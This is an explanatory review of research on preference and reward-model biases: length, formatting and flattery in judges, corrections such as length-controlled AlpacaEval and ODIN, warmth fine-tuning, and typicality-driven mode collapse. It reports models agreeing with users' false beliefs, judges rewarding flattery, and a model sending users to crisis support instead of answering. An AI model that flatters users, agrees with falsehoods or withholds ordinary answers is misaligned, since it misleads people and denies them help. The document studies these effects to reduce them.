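Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges, both to rank assistants and to produce training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which preferred the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. Newer judges may behave differently. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the preferences of model judges did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

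### Taking length and formatting out of a ranking

The AlpacaEval test uses GPT-4 Turbo as a judge to compare a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline model. The model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. The baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when researchers asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked it for as much detail as possible.

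Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, correct for this by fitting a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = σ(θ + φ × tanh(length difference / s) + ψγ)

Here θ is the model's advantage over the baseline apart from any effect of length, and φ measures how much the model gains from giving longer answers. The length difference is divided by its standard deviation, s, and the tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the request, γ, and how strongly it affects this model, ψ. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate.

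Suppose a model's answers are 600 characters longer than the baseline's on half the requests and the same length on the other half. It wins 68% of the first group and 40% of the second, so its ordinary win rate is 54%. The standard deviation of the length differences is 300, so the tanh term is about 0.96 for the first group and 0 for the second. Ignoring difficulty, fitting the regression gives θ = −0.41 and φ = 1.20, because σ(−0.41 + 1.20 × 0.96) is about 0.68 and σ(−0.41) is about 0.40. Setting the length term to zero gives a predicted win rate of 40% on every request, so the model now loses to the baseline.

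With the real data, the correction narrowed the range for the baseline model from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also reordered the leaderboard. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers averaged 1,388 characters, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%, while a fine-tuned Mistral model with answers averaging 2,616 characters fell from 34.9% to 30.0%.

The corrected ranking also agreed better with the one from Chatbot Arena, whose users vote between two anonymous models, with the correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This suggests that the GPT-4 judge had relied on length more than human voters did. It doesn't show that the corrected ranking is free of length bias, because the voters may have that bias too.

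A developer can also exploit the correction by cutting off answers on which a model does badly. The regression then attributes the losses to short length and predicts that the model would have won with longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers, the correction raised the win rate of the shortened answers from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty that keeps φ small reduced this to 12.2%, which was still above the uncorrected rate.

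Chatbot Arena's human votes need a similar correction. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. They added style to the Bradley–Terry model behind the ranking:

P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + w × (style of A − style of B))

Style control measures features of each answer, such as its length and its use of headers, bold text and lists, and gives each feature its own weight in w. The regression estimates these weights together with the strengths of all the models, and the ranking uses only the strengths. If voters like lists, for example, style control credits part of a list-heavy model's wins to the lists and lowers the model's estimated strength. Li and colleagues report that this correction changed the ranking. Unlike style control, which uses the same weights for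 every model, AlpacaEval estimates the effect of length separately for each model.

Arena's *Sentiment Control* extends the method to how positive an answer sounds, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a 2025 ranking that controls for length, formatting and loading time. If the aim is to judge the text, loading time is the easiest of these to justify controlling for, because it doesn't change the words.

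### Correcting the reward used in training

Correcting a leaderboard does not by itself change what an assistant learns. A developer could strengthen the KL penalty, but in the *ODIN* experiments (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), this kept responses from growing too long but lowered evaluation scores.

Subtracting a fixed amount per word from the reward is more direct, but the right amount varies between reward models. In the two-draft example, subtracting one point per 100 words exactly cancels the bias, but subtracting two would create an equally large bias towards short answers. When Huang and colleagues applied the same penalty to each of 33 reward models, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.29 to 0.21, because the penalty made some models score short answers higher.

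Post-hoc reward calibration estimates the length bias from answers that the reward model has already scored. It calculates the average reward for answers of about the same length and subtracts that average from each score. Suppose answers of around 40 words average 2.0 and answers of around 190 words average 3.5. The short draft's score of 2.4 becomes 0.4 and the long draft's score of 2.9 becomes −0.6, so the short draft, which has the right date, now ranks higher. A more refined version fits a local line through the scores at nearby lengths, giving the closest lengths the most weight and unusual scores less weight. The method needs no retraining and can correct 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor.

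This reduced the average correlation with length to 0.02. Combined with a fixed length penalty, it raised the reward models' average score by 3.11 points on RewardBench, a test of whether they can identify the better of two answers. A few models got worse, by about one point at most. Correcting for headers, lists and bold text instead of length gave a smaller gain of 1.86 points.

Compared with the original rewards, training on the corrected rewards also raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 7 points for Gemma 2 9B. The RewardBench result is more independent evidence, because this win rate discounts length and so favours training that does the same.

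ODIN separates length from quality while the reward model is still learning. The model's last layer produces two scores, and training uses their sum to predict which answer people prefer. A second training term pushes the scores apart:

|correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length

Training minimizes this term. Its lowest value is −1, when the length score correlates perfectly with length and the quality score has no correlation with length. For the long draft in the example, the total of 2.9 would ideally split into 1 for quality and 1.9 for length. The developer then discards the length score and trains the assistant on the quality score alone.

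Assistants trained with ODIN did better at a given answer length than those trained with a length penalty. This held for two training algorithms, though the judges were mainly models. Chen and colleagues ran fewer experiments with the penalty but matched the other settings. The second term removes only straight-line relationships between the quality score and length, so the score could still favour answers of medium length.

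A fourth approach adds new training pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer had a particular feature and used GPT-4o to add that feature to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models to prefer the chosen answer to the altered one. The table shows how often the reward models disagreed with the human majority after this training.

| Feature | Change in disagreement, in percentage points |
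|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and average RewardBench scores barely changed. Disagreement rose for flattery and lists because of overcorrection. The reward models already chose flattery less often than people did and lists about as often, and the new pairs made them avoid both. This weakness was predictable because the new pairs put the feature only in the losing answer. That could train a reward model to treat lists as bad, when it should learn that they don't determine which answer is better. Adding the feature to some of the winning answers would probably reduce the problem.

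### When detail and structure are part of the quality

Length and structure sometimes make an answer better. A user who asks how to prepare for a client meeting may need an agenda, and numbered steps are easier to follow than a dense paragraph. Removing the whole effect of length and structure therefore also removes information about quality.

This can go wrong with the post-hoc method. Suppose answers of around 190 words really are half a point better on average than answers of around 40 words, which raises the long answers' average reward from 3.5 to 4.0. The short answers average 2.0. A long answer with a quality of 2.3 scores 4.2, and a short one with a quality of 2 scores 2.4. Subtracting the averages leaves 0.2 for the long answer and 0.4 for the short one, so the worse answer gets the higher corrected score.

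Each correction makes a different assumption about what belongs to style.

| Correction | What it treats as style | When it removes real quality |
|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | Any link between a model's relative length and its wins | The model writes more on requests where detail helps |
| Style control in Chatbot Arena | The estimated effect of length and formatting on votes | Formatting makes answers clearer |
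| ODIN | Any straight-line link between score and length | Thorough answers tend to be better |
| Post-hoc calibration | Any difference in average reward between lengths | Answers of some lengths are better on average |
| Counterfactual pairs | The feature added to rejected answers | Users want that feature |

Dubois and colleagues want to measure the model's causal effect on the judge's verdict that does not pass through length. By that definition, an explanation that helps because it includes one more useful example gets no credit for the extra words. In the worked case above, the model might have won 68% of the requests with longer answers because those requests needed more detail. The difficulty term does not fully solve this, since it measures how hard a request is for the baseline, not how much detail the user needs.

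On RewardBench, removing the effect of length made nearly all reward models more accurate at identifying the better answer. This suggests that length wasn't mostly a sign of quality in that benchmark's answers, though it may be elsewhere. Training against lists, however, moved reward models further from human preferences. Jargon may also carry some information, since Hosking and colleagues found fewer factual errors in answers when they instructed models to use more complex language. Arena similarly warns that answers with a positive tone may also tend to be better.

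*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) proposes that models should match how often people use a stylistic feature in each genre. It examines a construction common in AI writing, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation". Boggia suggests that raters reward this construction because it sounds confident, but doesn't test this. In speeches, three Claude models used it 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 for human authors. In informal answers to questions, the models used it 1.3 times per 10,000 words, compared with 8.2 for people. Discouraging it everywhere would make the informal answers even less like human writing. The samples were small, and neither difference would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of genres tested.

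The frequency of a feature in human writing is still an imperfect target, because people also write badly and a user may want something unusual. A developer could learn more by varying length and accuracy independently and showing raters which facts are wrong. In the two-draft example, raters who know that the meeting is on 12 March should reject the longer draft, which gives the wrong date. If they still prefer a longer draft when both dates are right, the agenda it includes is probably useful to them, and it is reasonable for the reward model to score it somewhat higher.

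## Training for a preferred tone and its effect on accuracy

Suppose many users rewrite an assistant's stiff emails in a friendlier tone, and the developer trains the model on their versions. These corrections are stylistic, so they should change the model's tone without affecting its accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether that happens by training five models to sound warm and comparing their answers before and after.

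### Models trained to sound warm

The training texts came from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The researchers selected 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies, balanced across six kinds of request, such as factual questions and requests for advice. GPT-4o then rewrote each reply to sound warmer, with more empathy, informal language and reassurance. The researchers told it to preserve the exact meaning, content and factual accuracy, and compared a random sample of 50 rewrites with the originals.

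The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies. To measure warmth, they calculated how much more probable a reply was after words like "My friend said" than after words like "The stranger said". Warmth levelled off after two passes through the training data, so they tested the models at that point. Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

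The models answered 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as ordinary queries). They also answered 125 prompts that test whether a model promotes disinformation. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The original models' error rates were between 4% and 35%, so the average relative increase was about 60%. The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, which are higher than any of these averages and presumably cover the worst conditions.

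The researchers then added personal remarks to the questions. In one example, the user writes, "I'm feeling down about everything lately," and adds that they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the original models.

| What the message contained | Additional errors, in percentage points |
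|---|---|
| The question only | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| An emotion (sadness, anger or happiness) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no significant difference by themselves, so sadness accounts for most of the effect of emotion. Users' false beliefs also made the original models less accurate, but they affected the warm models more. About two-thirds of the 11-point gap existed even when the user stated no belief, so agreeing with users explains only part of it.

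### What the controls rule out

General damage from training is an unlikely explanation. The warm models did about as well as the originals on school mathematics problems and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, except that Llama 8B's MMLU score fell by 8.6 points. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so weaker safeguards are an unlikely cause too.

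The warm models also wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters instead of 877. Length explains very little of the increase in errors, because adjusting for it reduced the average increase only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

To check whether any fine-tuning on these conversations would have the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained the three largest models on replies rewritten in a cold style, which was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. They were significantly more accurate than the warm models in 79% of the test conditions. This makes it unlikely that the conversations or the training procedure caused the accuracy losses in these three models. The comparison is imperfect because warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. The researchers also had to use a lower learning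 rate for GPT-4o's cold training, which may do less harm to accuracy.

They also gave the original versions of these three models the same warmth instructions in a prompt. Accuracy often fell, but the drops were smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. When users stated false beliefs, the drops reached 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so damage to the weights can't explain these drops.

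Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn warmth and agreement together. People often soften the truth to protect a relationship, so warm language and agreement may tend to occur together in human writing. Human raters may also have rewarded warmth over correctness during earlier training. The results for sadness fit this explanation, since people are especially reluctant to contradict a sad friend. The results with prompts also fit, since they suggest that the association existed before the fine-tuning. But the study didn't test where the association came from, and the explanation works less well for plain trivia questions, which involve nobody to comfort or contradict.

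### Damage from ordinary fine-tuning

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added a control missing from the earlier study by fine-tuning some models on the original ShareGPT replies and others on warm versions of them. They used 15,870 conversations and three models with about 8 billion weights each. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

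| Model (original replies / warm replies) | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −9 / −9 | −2 / −6 | −2 / −3 |
| Qwen3 8B | −9 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −3 / −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | −3 / −2 | −14 / −5 | −10 / −9 |

The average loss was about 6 points with either set of replies. Shi and colleagues attribute most of it to distribution shift, meaning that the training data differed from the tests. ShareGPT consists of long conversations, while the tests use single questions.

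This is good evidence that fine-tuning can reduce accuracy in small models without any change in tone, but it doesn't refute the result for larger models. The cold control covered only GPT-4o and models with at least 32 billion weights, while Shi and colleagues trained only small ones. The one model that both teams trained, Llama 8B, had no cold control and was the one that lost general knowledge in the first study. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found accuracy losses in free-text answers and little change on multiple-choice MMLU.

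Shi and colleagues next trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. One version used a warm tone throughout, and the other matched the tone to the task: direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm for correcting users, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. With the warm version, the average loss on the three tests in the table fell to less than 1 point. But many examples came from the training portions of the test datasets, so the training included questions similar to those in the tests. There was also no version with a neutral tone, so it is hard to tell how much the warmth itself lowered scores.

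The warm version did worse on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Honesty scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three models. With matched tones, they fell by 8 and 6 points in two models and rose by 20 in the third. Both versions used the same user prompts, so distribution shift alone does not explain this difference well. But in the ShareGPT experiment, warm replies led to better MASK scores than the original replies did, so the evidence on honesty is mixed.

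### Less room for reasoning and caveats

A request for short answers can reduce accuracy by leaving no space to correct a false premise in the question. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) compared neutral instructions with instructions to answer briefly. Some of the questions came from satirical articles, such as which country plans to send elite units to secure French institutions if a particular party wins the elections. A model can name a country in one word, but it needs at least a sentence to explain that the story is false. Asking for brevity made 11 of 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%.

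Brevity can also improve accuracy. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) limited models to 50 words on mathematical problems and 10 on reading questions. The accuracy of large models rose from 40.2% to about 66.5%, while that of small models fell by 3.1 points. Hakim argues that large models tend to elaborate until they make mistakes.

But the experiment used only 115 of 1,485 problems, chosen because large models had done worse on them than small ones. When problems are selected because models did badly on them under one prompt, almost any new prompt is likely to bring some improvement. Requiring an answer without reasoning lowered accuracy for both groups.

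Fixed formats have a similar effect on reasoning. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, asked ten models to answer mathematics, science and logic questions either freely or in one of four formats, such as JSON, which other software can read. When the prompt asked for a format, the average accuracy of six open models fell by 0.9 to 6.6 points. Three newer commercial models improved slightly, so the loss isn't inevitable.

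Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant loss of accuracy, 36 showed the loss when the prompt just asked for the format. The software that developers often use to block invalid output was therefore not the main cause. Formatted answers were shorter than free-form ones 71% of the time, and models were most likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one when the formatted answer was much shorter or much longer.

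*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) gives a more extreme example. On hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points when it had to use JSON or XML, while the stronger GPT-4o lost 12 to 13. When GPT-4o-mini had to respond by calling a software function, its accuracy fell to 10% because it filled in the answer without writing its reasoning first.

The evidence on simple language is less direct. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025) cites studies in which making medical or scientific text more readable often introduced errors and omissions. But *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) describes a competition in which the best systems rivalled people in accuracy and completeness when rewriting medical abstracts, though not in simplicity or brevity. These systems were given the text to simplify, so staying accurate was probably easier for them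 than for a model that must find an answer and simplify it at the same time.

### Settling the content before the style

Lee and colleagues had a model answer freely first, then put its answer into the required format in a second step. Compared with doing both at once, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before giving a formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and reduced it in 11.

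The two-step method also helped with writing. Asking Qwen3 8B to write in LaTeX, a typesetting format, lowered the judged quality of its writing by 13.7 points, and formatting in a second step reduced the loss to 6.1 points. The scratchpad didn't eliminate the loss.

Reasoning first can also make a model less accurate if it works out how to satisfy a demand at the expense of the facts. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) asked models for journal articles in computer science, a field that publishes heavily at conferences. Models without reasoning broke the restriction 66% to 75% of the time but mostly listed real papers. Reasoning models followed it more often, but did so by distorting the facts. This was a restriction on content, so a request for a particular tone may not have the same effect.

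None of these studies tested the two-step method for warmth. For the client email, the assistant could first establish that the meeting is on 12 March and then make the wording friendlier. A friendly rewrite might turn "The meeting is on 12 March, not the 13th" into "Either day works!", so software could check that the email still gives the correct date.

Tone probably has to be separated from content when the model answers, not only in its training examples. Ibrahim and colleagues' examples were rewritten to change the tone while keeping the content constant, yet models trained on them still became less accurate.

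A simpler option is to prompt the model to put accuracy before warmth. Shi and colleagues compared such a prompt with the warmth instructions from the earlier study. With the accuracy-first prompt, Llama 8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA was 79.9%, compared with 57.9% with the warm one, but its empathy score on counselling questions was lower, at 3.78 compared with 4.67. On a separate test of sycophancy, Llama still sided with the user 77% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 89%.

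Developers can also mix examples that require accuracy into the style training. The 4,803 examples with matched tones are a partial test of this. About 15% of them taught the model to be firm when users were wrong, but Llama's rate of non-sycophantic answers rose only from 3.7% to 9.6%. Ibrahim and colleagues propose, but didn't test, training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. In a preliminary experiment with one model, Shi and colleagues used a reward centred on empathy, and accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 35% to 29%.

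Ordinary accuracy tests can miss the damage, whatever the training method. A developer could ask each question in four versions: alone, with a false belief, with an expression of sadness, and with both. Some versions could include true beliefs, to check that the model still accepts them. Comparing the new model with one trained on the same replies in their original tone would separate the effect of the tone from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

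Developers also need to run the same test on the original model. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical reasoning questions, the accuracy of the original Llama 8B fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred users to crisis support instead of answering. The versions trained on the 4,803 examples each lost only about 4 points. A developer who tested only the trained versions might blame the training for this weakness, even though the training had reduced it.

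## The pull towards familiar text

A user who changes "Hey" to "Dear" may want more formality or may just be used to reading "Dear". If people tend to approve of text that resembles what they have read before, a system that learns from their approval will write what its readers expect, even where an unusual answer would have been just as good.

### Why familiar text can seem better

People tend to like things more after repeated encounters, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect (usually cited to Robert Zajonc, 1968). A related idea is processing fluency, or how easily a person takes something in. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman linked fluency to aesthetic pleasure in *Processing fluency and aesthetic pleasure* (2004), and other research suggests that people also tend to judge easily processed statements as more truthful. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues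 draw on this literature to argue that people who compare AI answers favour the more conventional one, a tendency they call typicality bias.

Typicality bias should matter most when two answers are about equally good. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, note that some cognitive biases are stronger when people have no well-formed preference. Their review applies findings from psychology to machine learning, and they say it needs follow-up experiments. Typicality bias needs them too, since liking a familiar picture is different from preferring a familiar email.

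### How a small bias narrows a model

Zhang and colleagues write the reward for a response y to a request x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how useful the response really is, and π_ref is the reference model, whose probabilities are used to measure how typical a text is. The number α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise that depends only on the request. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally useful responses gets the higher reward.

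As in the earlier greeting example, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. The noise term is the same for every response to a request, so it cancels in the rescaling. The typicality term becomes

exp[(α/β) log π_ref(y | x)] = π_ref(y | x)^(α/β)

and combines with the reference probability already there:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp[r_true(x, y)/β], where γ = 1 + α/β

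Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, and raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 shifts probability from the small ones to the large ones.

Suppose a model has two equally good ways to open an email and uses them 60% and 40% of the time. If α is twice β, then γ is 3, so the new probabilities are proportional to the cubes of the old ones, 0.216 and 0.064. That makes them about 77% and 23%. Rarer options lose a larger share of their probability, so with five equally good openings at 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, the same power raises the first to 49% and cuts the last to under 2%. In the extreme case, which researchers call mode collapse, a model gives nearly the same answer every time.

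An unusual answer can still become as likely as a familiar one, but it has to be better by a larger margin. With β = 1, the 40% opening must be 0.41 reward units better to become as likely as the 60% one if there is no bias, and 1.22 units better if γ = 3. A stronger KL penalty weakens the pull towards familiar text. Doubling β lowers γ from 3 to 2, which changes the split to 69% and 31%. But even a very strong penalty can't make the model more varied than the reference.

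### Evidence for the bias in preference data

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both responses answered the same request and had equal correctness ratings. They then calculated each response's average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) under two base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When the difference in typicality between two responses moved from one standard deviation below average to one above, the more typical response's chance of a higher helpfulness rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

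These estimates can't be put directly into the formula for γ because they use log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response, which falls as the response gets longer. Taken literally, the derivation predicts a preference for short answers, but many reward models favor long ones. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A clear, well-ordered answer may be both easier to predict and more helpful, in which case part of α reflects good writing.

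In four other preference datasets, a base model gave the preferred response the higher probability in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence about human taste, because the comparison didn't control for correctness and GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the datasets.

Typicality bias is also unlikely to be the main cause of narrowing in every model. Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of Tülu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, write poems, and scored how much the poems differed in meaning. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after training on example answers and 10.8% after training on preferences. About 70% of the loss came before the preference training that the derivation describes. Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias "fundamental" but also present it as an addition to other known causes, and the second description fits these numbers better.

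### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, changes only the prompt. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and software can then pick one according to those probabilities. The theory is that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt, which is a well-worn joke when the user asks for one joke and a varied list when the user asks for a range of jokes. In one example, five separate requests for a joke about cars all produced the same pun about a fork in the road, while Verbalized Sampling produced five different jokes.

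The method increased diversity scores in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Human raters also judged the similarity of pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One response per request | A plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list produced nearly all of the improvement. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones, whose writing sometimes got worse. Writing five candidates also takes more computation than writing one. Zhang and colleagues report no loss of factual accuracy, but variety is useful only where several answers are acceptable, which is not the case when a client needs the date of a meeting.

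Other tests have been less favourable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models for as many valid answers as possible to simple questions. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the original Verbalized Sampling prompt reached 77.6% coverage. A plain request for all the answers reached 76.3% as a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and 92.8% as an ordinary prompt. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) used a related instruction, asking Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, for stories to which it would give a probability under 10%. These stories were no less predictable to another model than Zephyr's ordinary ones. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that Zephyr turned to melodrama, with apocalypses and hidden rooms, which may be easy for a language model to predict.

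### Whether model judges share the preference

A model judge that favours predictable text could introduce typicality bias without any human involvement. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that model judges gave higher scores than people did to text the models could easily predict, regardless of who wrote it.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this could explain why judges favour answers from related models. It used four model families, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. For 194 requests, judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders. No judge saw answers it had written itself. The study compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Qwen's judge could have preferred them for their quality alone. Qwen's answers received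 62.0% support from Qwen's judge and 54.4% from the others. All four families showed such a gap, averaging 6.7 percentage points.

Judges also predicted their own family's answers more easily, giving each token a typical probability of about 50%, compared with about 25% for other families' answers. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

Awuni and colleagues warn against reading the 61% as the share of favouritism that familiarity causes. Some other factor could make related answers both more predictable and more highly rated, and predictability may partly reflect quality that the judge rightly values. Adding a variable to this kind of model can also shift its coefficients, even without a causal link. Accounting for human verdicts on a subset of the answers did not reduce the family effect, which is evidence that quality isn't the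 whole explanation. But the two human labellers agreed on only about two-thirds of the pairs, so their verdicts could have missed small differences in quality.

Some of what judges find familiar may be common to all chatbots. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-examined an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between human and AI descriptions of products, research papers and films. Each model chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Models favoured their own descriptions by only a further 1.9 points, which could easily be chance. The experiment could reliably detect only advantages of about 3.4 points or more, so a smaller one may exist. The experiment also didn't measure predictability, so something other than familiarity could explain the shared preference.

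If training on familiar text also made models favor it when judging, the narrowing would reinforce itself. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by following two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from base model to finished assistant. At each stage, the models wrote short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The stories became more predictable with training. Their average surprise per token, measured with a base model from the other family, fell by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr. Nearly all of that drop came during training on example answers, the same stage that caused most of the loss of variety in Tülu.

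The judges changed much less. When asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point. With only ten writing prompts, the data can't rule out growth of up to about 2.7 points on a typical pair of stories, or about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. Training did make judges more sensitive to the order of the stories. It also made answers about which text was more "creative" unreliable, with one Zephyr judge choosing a scrambled copy of a story over the original 87% of the time.

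This result concerns what training adds, so it is compatible with the findings on judges' preferences. The untrained OLMo-2 judge already slightly preferred predictable stories, while the untrained Zephyr judge showed no clear preference. Both families are also small, and no judge judged stories from its own family.

A decisive test would vary predictability while holding quality constant, as Awuni and colleagues recommend. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to create pairs of stories that differed in this way and failed. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes improbable words more likely, produced less predictable stories, but some contradicted themselves. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. Eight pairs are too few to prove much, but the result illustrates why a preference for predictable text can be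 hard to distinguish from a preference for text that makes sense. The estimates of α from human ratings may also reflect a preference for text that makes sense.

### How one user's style could narrow

Corrections from one user could produce a similar effect in a personal assistant. Suppose the user likes two openings equally, and the assistant uses them 60% and 40% of the time. Each month, the developer trains the user's copy of the model on new feedback, with a mild typicality bias that gives γ = 1.5. If each month's model becomes the reference for the next, the first opening's share rises to 65%, 71%, 80% and 89% over four months. If the developer keeps the original model as the reference, both in training and in the typicality term, the share rises to 65% in the first month and stays there.

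An assistant with stored memory could come to use a narrower range of phrases without any training. Suppose it opens 95 of 100 emails with "Dear" and five with "Hey", and the user changes none of them. A count of accepted greetings favors "Dear" 95 to 5, even though the user accepted both greetings every time. Comparing acceptance rates avoids this mistake, but only while the assistant still writes "Hey" occasionally. Once it stops, the user can no longer accept "Hey", and every unedited "Dear" looks like more evidence that the user prefers it.

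The past writing that such a system learns from may also be less personal than it appears. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to complete writing tasks where personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. Participants did some tasks alone. For others, they supplied the details and then edited a draft from OpenAI's o4-mini to sound like themselves. The researchers compared the texts using a model that measures similarity of style, and reported each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

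Editing moved the drafts towards each person's unassisted writing (g = 0.55) and away from AI text (g = −0.41). But the edited drafts still resembled AI text much more than the person's own writing, with a difference of 1.43. They were also more alike across participants than unassisted writing was, and each person's edited drafts were closer in style to other people's edited drafts than to their own unassisted writing. Participants still thought their edited drafts represented their style as well as the texts they had written themselves.

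An assistant that treated these edited drafts as samples of the user's style would therefore learn many of the AI's habits as if they were the user's. Its next draft would contain those habits, and the user, with more reason to find them familiar, might leave even more in place. This next round is an inference, because Baumler and colleagues measured a single round of editing, and their drafts came from a model that did not learn from the edits. Their results show that edited text is a biased record of personal style, but not that style narrows further with each round.

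### Keeping alternatives available

Showing the user several drafts can help guard against this. A choice between "Dear" and "Hey" is better evidence of preference than an unedited "Dear", because the system knows which alternative the user saw and passed over. But the drafts must differ. *PRISM* (2026) points out that repeated samples from a collapsed model tend to be the same, so five drafts may contain only one idea. Asking for different approaches in a single request, as Verbalized Sampling does, is more promising. Developers also need to check that the additional drafts are good, and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) notes that most evaluations measure either diversity or quality, but not both.

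The developer could also reserve a small share of drafts for exploration. If the assistant tries another style in 5% of drafts, a user has a 64% chance of seeing at least one alternative within 20 emails. The drawback is an occasional draft that the user has to change. It makes sense to limit exploration to matters of taste in low-stakes messages, and never to vary a date or a preference that the user has stated outright. The assistant should record which drafts were experiments so it can compare acceptance rates fairly.

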